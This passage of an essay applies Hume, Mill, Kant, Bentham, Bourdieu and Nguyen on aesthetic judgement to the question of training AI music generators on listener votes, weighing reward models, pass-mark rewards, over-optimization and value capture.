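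Finding the judges is difficult. If good judges are people who like good works, and good works are those that good judges like, the definition is circular. Hume replied that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. Works admired for many ages also provide a starting point. A developer could give raters pairs of old songs they had never heard. The songs in each pair would have been equally popular when new, but only one would still have an audience. Raters who usually picked that one could then judge new songs.

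Hume's own verdicts are a reason not to be too confident in this. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby equal to Milton, but many later critics have rated Bunyan higher. Hume could answer that later critics corrected his mistake over time, but a correction that takes two centuries is too slow to use as a training signal.

Hume also allowed for disagreements in which nobody is wrong. At twenty a reader's favourite might be Ovid, at forty Horace and at fifty Tacitus. Some people prefer comedy and others tragedy, and Hume called such preferences "innocent and unavoidable". His judges could therefore put Milton above Ogilby without putting tragedy above comedy. A reward model fitted to their votes would rank everything, including pairs that Hume thought had no ranking.

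### Why a listener should care what judges enjoy

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why, even if Hume's judges exist and agree, anyone else should care what they prefer. He called this the real problem with Hume's standard. A listener who loves power ballads already has music she enjoys, and it isn't obvious why it should matter to her that some other people get more out of Beethoven's late quartets.

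Levinson starts with masterpieces, the works that people in many times and places have found rewarding. Ideal critics are people who can appreciate these works fully. They also know easier music, so their preferences indicate which works have the most to offer a listener who learns to hear them. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* builds on Levinson's work and treats the standard as a tool for prediction, which we want because it helps us find the works that will please us most.

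On this reading, the judges' verdict is a forecast about the listener, and it could be wrong for her. Developing a taste takes time and can make her enjoy old favorites less. Suppose she rates ballads 7 out of 10 for enjoyment and quartets 3, and that after a year of careful listening she would rate them 4 and 9. If quartets make up a share s of what she hears, her average rating goes from 7 − 4s to 4 + 5s, which is an increase only if s is above one third.

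The same calculation suggests that narrowing could do harm that wouldn't show up in votes. If generators supplied fewer and fewer demanding works, s would fall, and listeners would have less reason to learn to enjoy such works. Voting for ballads would then be a sensible response to what was available, but it would also help keep the supply narrow.

Levinson saw a further problem in the advice to become an ideal critic. If all ideal critics enjoy the same works, anyone who becomes one may lose part of what makes their taste their own. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that his solutions fail, but that the problem may not be genuine. Hume's innocent differences in taste give one reason to accept the second claim, since even excellent judges can have different favourites.

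### Mill's vote among people who know both

John Stuart Mill proposed a similar selection in *Utilitarianism* (1861) and was more explicit about the voting. He held that pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake, but that some pleasures are better in kind than others. To compare two pleasures, he would ask people who had experienced both. The better pleasure was the one that nearly all of them decidedly preferred, and if they disagreed, the majority's verdict was final. He knew of no test other than "the general suffrage of those who are familiar with both", even for deciding which of two pains is worse.

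Mill counts only the preferences of people who know both options, which can reverse a popular vote. In a hypothetical vote between pop and jazz, 900 of 1,000 people have heard only pop and vote for it. The other 100 know both well and prefer jazz by 70 to 30. Pop wins with 93% of all votes, but jazz wins with 70% if only those 100 votes count.

But the 100 people in Mill's electorate selected themselves. Most people who disliked jazz on first hearing would have stopped listening long before they knew it well, so the people who know both kinds of music tend to like jazz. A fairer test would pick listeners at random, have them spend a few months with each kind, and then ask all of them which they prefer.

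Mill also made his test hard to fail. He admitted that many people who love noble things in their youth later drift towards easier pleasures. He argued that they had first lost their capacity for the better ones, a capacity he called "a very tender plant". That must be true of some people. But if it is true of everyone who tries both jazz and pop and settles on pop, no vote could ever count against jazz.

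The test is also poorly suited to ranking songs. Under its strongest form, one pleasure is superior to another only if people who know both wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. Few jazz lovers would trade a favourite record for all the pop they will ever hear, or give up all that pop for the record. Mill was mainly comparing ways of life, such as a thoughtful person's and a contented fool's.

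Despite the weaknesses in his argument, John Stuart Mill's distinction between happiness and contentment matters for any system built on ratings. He noted that a person with a low capacity for enjoyment is the easiest to satisfy completely. An average star rating may therefore be higher because the songs are better or because the listeners expect less.

### Kant's demand for agreement

Hume and Mill both thought that the right people's responses settle what is good. Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), denied that anybody's responses could settle it. He observed that someone who says Canary wine is pleasant will accept the correction that it is pleasant "to me", but someone who calls a poem beautiful won't, because they are demanding that others agree as well as expressing a personal liking.

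According to Kant, a person who calls something beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree, not that everyone will. A survey can disprove a prediction that everyone will agree, but it can't disprove the claim that they ought to. If 95% of people dislike a poem that someone calls beautiful, that person can still say that the 95% are missing something.

Kant therefore held that a judgement of taste can't rest on "a collection of votes". Someone who finds a building ugly won't find it beautiful because a hundred people praise it. He may pretend to, or begin to wonder whether he has seen enough buildings to judge, but he has to look again to change his verdict. Kant allowed that long agreement between ages and nations, the evidence that impressed Hume, is some sign of a shared basis for taste, but he called it "weak indeed and scarce sufficient to raise a presumption".

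He still had to explain what entitles anyone to make such a demand. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pleasure in beauty doesn't depend on wanting anything from the object, so it doesn't come from the private circumstances of the person who feels it.
2. It must come instead from imagination and understanding, which are working together freely, without a rule that says what the object should be.
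3. Everyone needs these two capacities in order to know anything at all.
4. So everyone can feel the same pleasure, and each person may demand it of the others.

*Kant's Deduction of Judgments of Taste* describes a well-known difficulty. If having the shared capacities is enough to produce the pleasure, then every object should produce it, and everything is beautiful. If it isn't enough, the pleasure needs some further condition, which other people may not meet, and the demand for everyone's agreement loses its support. José Luis Fernández defends a weaker reading, in which the demand is only an "analogical ought", meaning that people speak as if their pleasure could command everyone's agreement. That fits how people talk about art, but a popular vote conflicts less with this weaker demand.

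Even if the argument succeeds, votes might still be useful evidence of beauty, just as the height of the liquid in a thermometer is a good guide to temperature without being temperature itself. Kant thought this evidence weak, but whether he was right depends partly on what actual voters are like, which his analysis of the word "beautiful" can't establish.

Kant may have a stronger objection to the question voters are asked. A listener who picks one of two songs reports what pleases her, which he could regard as no different from liking a wine. A developer could test whether this matters by asking half the voters which song they prefer and the other half which song other people ought to appreciate. If the answers hardly differed, the distinction would make little practical difference to training.

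Kant was also suspicious of averages. He thought that laying the images of a thousand men over one another would produce a figure of average proportions with no faults and no character, which he called "merely academically correct". His objection is to averaging works, not votes, so it applies more directly to a generator's imitation of the works it was trained on than to preference training.

Kant did sometimes appeal to experience. A pepper garden with its plants in parallel rows had charmed the traveller William Marsden, who was worn out by Sumatra's wild scenery. Kant replied that Marsden should try spending a whole day there. He thought strict regularity pleases as a change but soon becomes tiresome, a prediction that repeated votes could test.

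### Value as pleasure, taste as class

The simplest opposing view is that a work's aesthetic value is just the pleasure it gives. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote that push-pin, a children's game, is worth as much as music and poetry if it gives as much pleasure. He added that everybody can play push-pin, while only a few enjoy poetry and music.

This view has the advantage of explaining why art matters to anyone. If nobody could ever enjoy a symphony, in any mood or after any amount of study, it's hard to see what would be good about it. The view also treats people who like simple songs as the authorities on their own enjoyment.

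The most popular song isn't necessarily the best. Suppose song A gives each of 900 people one more unit of pleasure than song B would, while another 100 people would each get twelve more units from B. A would win a vote by nine to one, but B would give 300 more units of pleasure in total. Someone who values only pleasure should therefore reject the popularity ranking in this case and look for a better measure.

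People who believe that quality is nothing but enjoyment can still object to homogenization. On their view, a new song's value is the pleasure it adds to everything else on offer. The hundredth ballad adds little for people who already have ninety-nine like it, while the only waltz might add a lot. A vote between two songs heard in isolation doesn't measure that added pleasure.

Some philosophers count only certain pleasures toward a work's aesthetic value. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, C. Thi Nguyen describes Kendall Walton as tying aesthetic value to a work's capacity to appropriately give people the pleasure of admiring it and recognizing that it earned their admiration. This excludes some gimmicks, but a count of pleased listeners can't show whether a work earned their pleasure.

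The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu attacked the idea of better judges on different grounds. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys of French people from the 1960s to argue that taste follows class and education. Highly educated people were more likely to choose Bach's *The Well-Tempered Clavier*, for example, while working-class people were more likely to choose Strauss's *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that families and schools pass on the knowledge and habits that make difficult art enjoyable, and that people then mistake this inheritance for natural refinement. In his view, refined taste marks people as higher class and helps make their position look deserved.

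Bourdieu had Kant in mind. Looking at a picture for its form alone, without wanting anything from it, comes more easily to people who don't have to worry about money. The capacity Kant described as shared by all humanity might then be the attitude of a comfortable minority. Hume's essay supports this suspicion somewhat, since he remarked that even the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration.

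Bourdieu's argument suggests that judges' agreement is weaker evidence of merit if they share an upbringing, as it is for writers who trained together. But the origin of a taste doesn't show that it is mistaken.

Bourdieu thought that circumstances shape working-class taste as much as elite taste, so a popular vote also reflects what people learned to like. His argument therefore gives developers no reason to trust the public more than expert judges.

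### Nguyen on the point of judging

Nguyen starts by observing that people seem to want correct opinions about art, since they reread books, argue and point out details. Yet they won't simply defer to an expert, as they would to a doctor. That refusal would make no sense if being right were all that mattered.

Nguyen gives the example of Brandon, who looks only at the paintings his museum audio tour picks out and accepts its judgement of each one after seeing the details for himself. Brandon's opinions are mostly right and come from looking at the actual pictures, but his experience of art seems to be missing something. Nguyen compares appreciation to a game. When he plays board games with his spouse, both try to win, but neither studies strategy guides alone, because a one-sided match would be no fun. They try to win for the sake of playing. He thinks people likewise try to make correct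 judgements for the sake of the looking, listening and thinking involved.

Nguyen's challenge differs from Kant's. He objects to how people use a score, but he could accept that the score was perfectly accurate, because he believes that aesthetic judgements can be correct. If two friends disagree about the animated film *Paprika*, and one of them ends the argument by pointing out that 83% of critics on Rotten Tomatoes liked it, the friends have lost a reason to watch it again.

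He also argues that counting positive judgements misses much of the value. He used to enjoy fast food and frozen dinners. After a trip with a friend who knew more about food, he went home to a small town where most of what he could buy now bored him. He liked far fewer meals, which is all a thumbs-up button would have recorded, yet he thinks his life with food had improved in important ways. Someone who values only pleasure could insist that his life had become worse, at least until he moved. The story doesn't refute that view, but it does show that people can like fewer things as a result of learning something.

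Nguyen and technology companies mean different things by "engagement". Technology companies count a video as highly engaging if it keeps someone watching for three hours, even if she is barely paying attention. For Nguyen, a two-minute song is more engaging than that video if it makes her stop, replay a chord change and wonder how it works.

His account fits music less well when people play it to fall asleep or to keep pace on a run. A lullaby that invited close analysis would be a bad one. The comparison with games may also be unnecessary, since a listener could pay close attention because she enjoys the music, without aiming for a correct verdict.

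A rule against deferring to other people's judgments of art applies to those appreciating it. *Art as a Shelter from Science* presents such rules as ones people made to shape an activity they cherish. A librarian choosing which records to buy isn't engaged in that activity, and can consult borrowing figures without defeating its purpose. A developer can arguably use votes in the same way, as long as the resulting songs leave listeners something to do in appreciating them.

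### What each complaint asks of a training target

If popularity is only a noisy measure of quality, collecting more votes reduces the random error. With 100 votes on a pair of equally liked songs, chance alone typically moves the result by about five percentage points, so a 55–45 split may be due to chance. With 10,000 votes, it moves the result by about half a point. But more votes don't correct errors that most votes share, such as the effect of promotion, so a developer may also need to collect votes differently.

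Collecting more votes from the wrong people only makes a developer more confident in the wrong answer. Hume would choose raters who have shown that they notice details, and Mill would choose raters who know both kinds of music well. Rewards built from professional writers' edits already use different judges. Bourdieu's work suggests recruiting judges with different kinds of upbringing and reporting who they were. To respect the differences in taste that Hume considered innocent, a developer would train separate reward models for lovers of comedy and lovers of tragedy.

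If quality isn't a quantity of responses, votes might still be good evidence of it, but recruiting more voters or different ones wouldn't remove the danger of over-optimization. The remedy would be to treat votes as one piece of evidence among several and avoid pushing any single score as high as possible.

### Whether training can do without a score

A developer can reply that any training needs a measurable standard, because training adjusts a model to improve a number. Even a generator trained without votes is adjusted to raise the probability of the works in its collection, and whoever assembled the collection decided what it would imitate. If the developer refuses to score the outputs, that earlier standard still applies, and no one has to defend it. A developer who consistently releases some versions and rejects others is also ranking them.

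This strong reply refutes the idea that training could avoid measurement altogether. But it doesn't show that quality is whatever the number measures, or that the number has to rank every song.

One alternative is a pass mark, which gives a reward of 1 to every song without obvious faults and 0 to every faulty song. In the earlier three-style example, small differences in score at β = 0.1 cut waltzes from 25% of the output to 0.4%. If a tenth of each style is faulty, a pass mark at the same β cuts faulty songs to about one in 200,000 and leaves each style's share unchanged. Mistakes in the test also do less harm. If it wrongly failed half of all waltzes, their share would drop to about 16%, not to 0.4%.

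The drawback is that a pass mark can't distinguish a masterpiece from a competent song. It removes bad work, but beyond that the original collection determines the result, so it would suit someone who thinks that votes can reveal faults but not greatness. Somebody also has to set the mark, and to that extent the developer's reply still holds.

The other response is to keep the score but control how people use it. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a person or group with rich or half-formed values encounters a simple, usually numerical, version of them and comes to let it dominate their decisions without adapting it. *Value Capture in Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) quotes Nguyen's shorter description from an interview: "the simplified version takes over".

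Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law school rankings. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as academic research or serving the local community, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to want only to attend the highest-ranked school that would take them. Schools that stuck to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations, and most gave it up. The schools could have been responding to incentives, but Nguyen argues that applicants were using the ranking instead of thinking about what they wanted.

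He accepts some uses of metrics. A person who wants to feel healthier can aim for a daily step count, provided that she checks now and then whether the walking is helping and drops the target if it isn't. The number is then a proxy that serves her fuller idea of health. The problem is harder to spot when people still describe their values in the old terms but judge every decision by the metric. A company could sincerely say that it wants to make great music and still always release the model with the highest win rate.

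That suggests a test of whether a developer has kept control of its score. The developer should at some point have released a version that lost the vote, or changed the measure because the music that scored well had become dull. Switching from win rates to retention and then following retention just as strictly wouldn't count.

When a developer overrides the votes, decisions also become harder to explain and check than when they follow a metric. They then depend on somebody's taste, and because Bourdieu argued that taste reflects social position, it is fair to ask whose. The developer could respond by publishing the vote, the names of the people who overruled it, their reasons, and examples from both versions so that listeners could judge for themselves.
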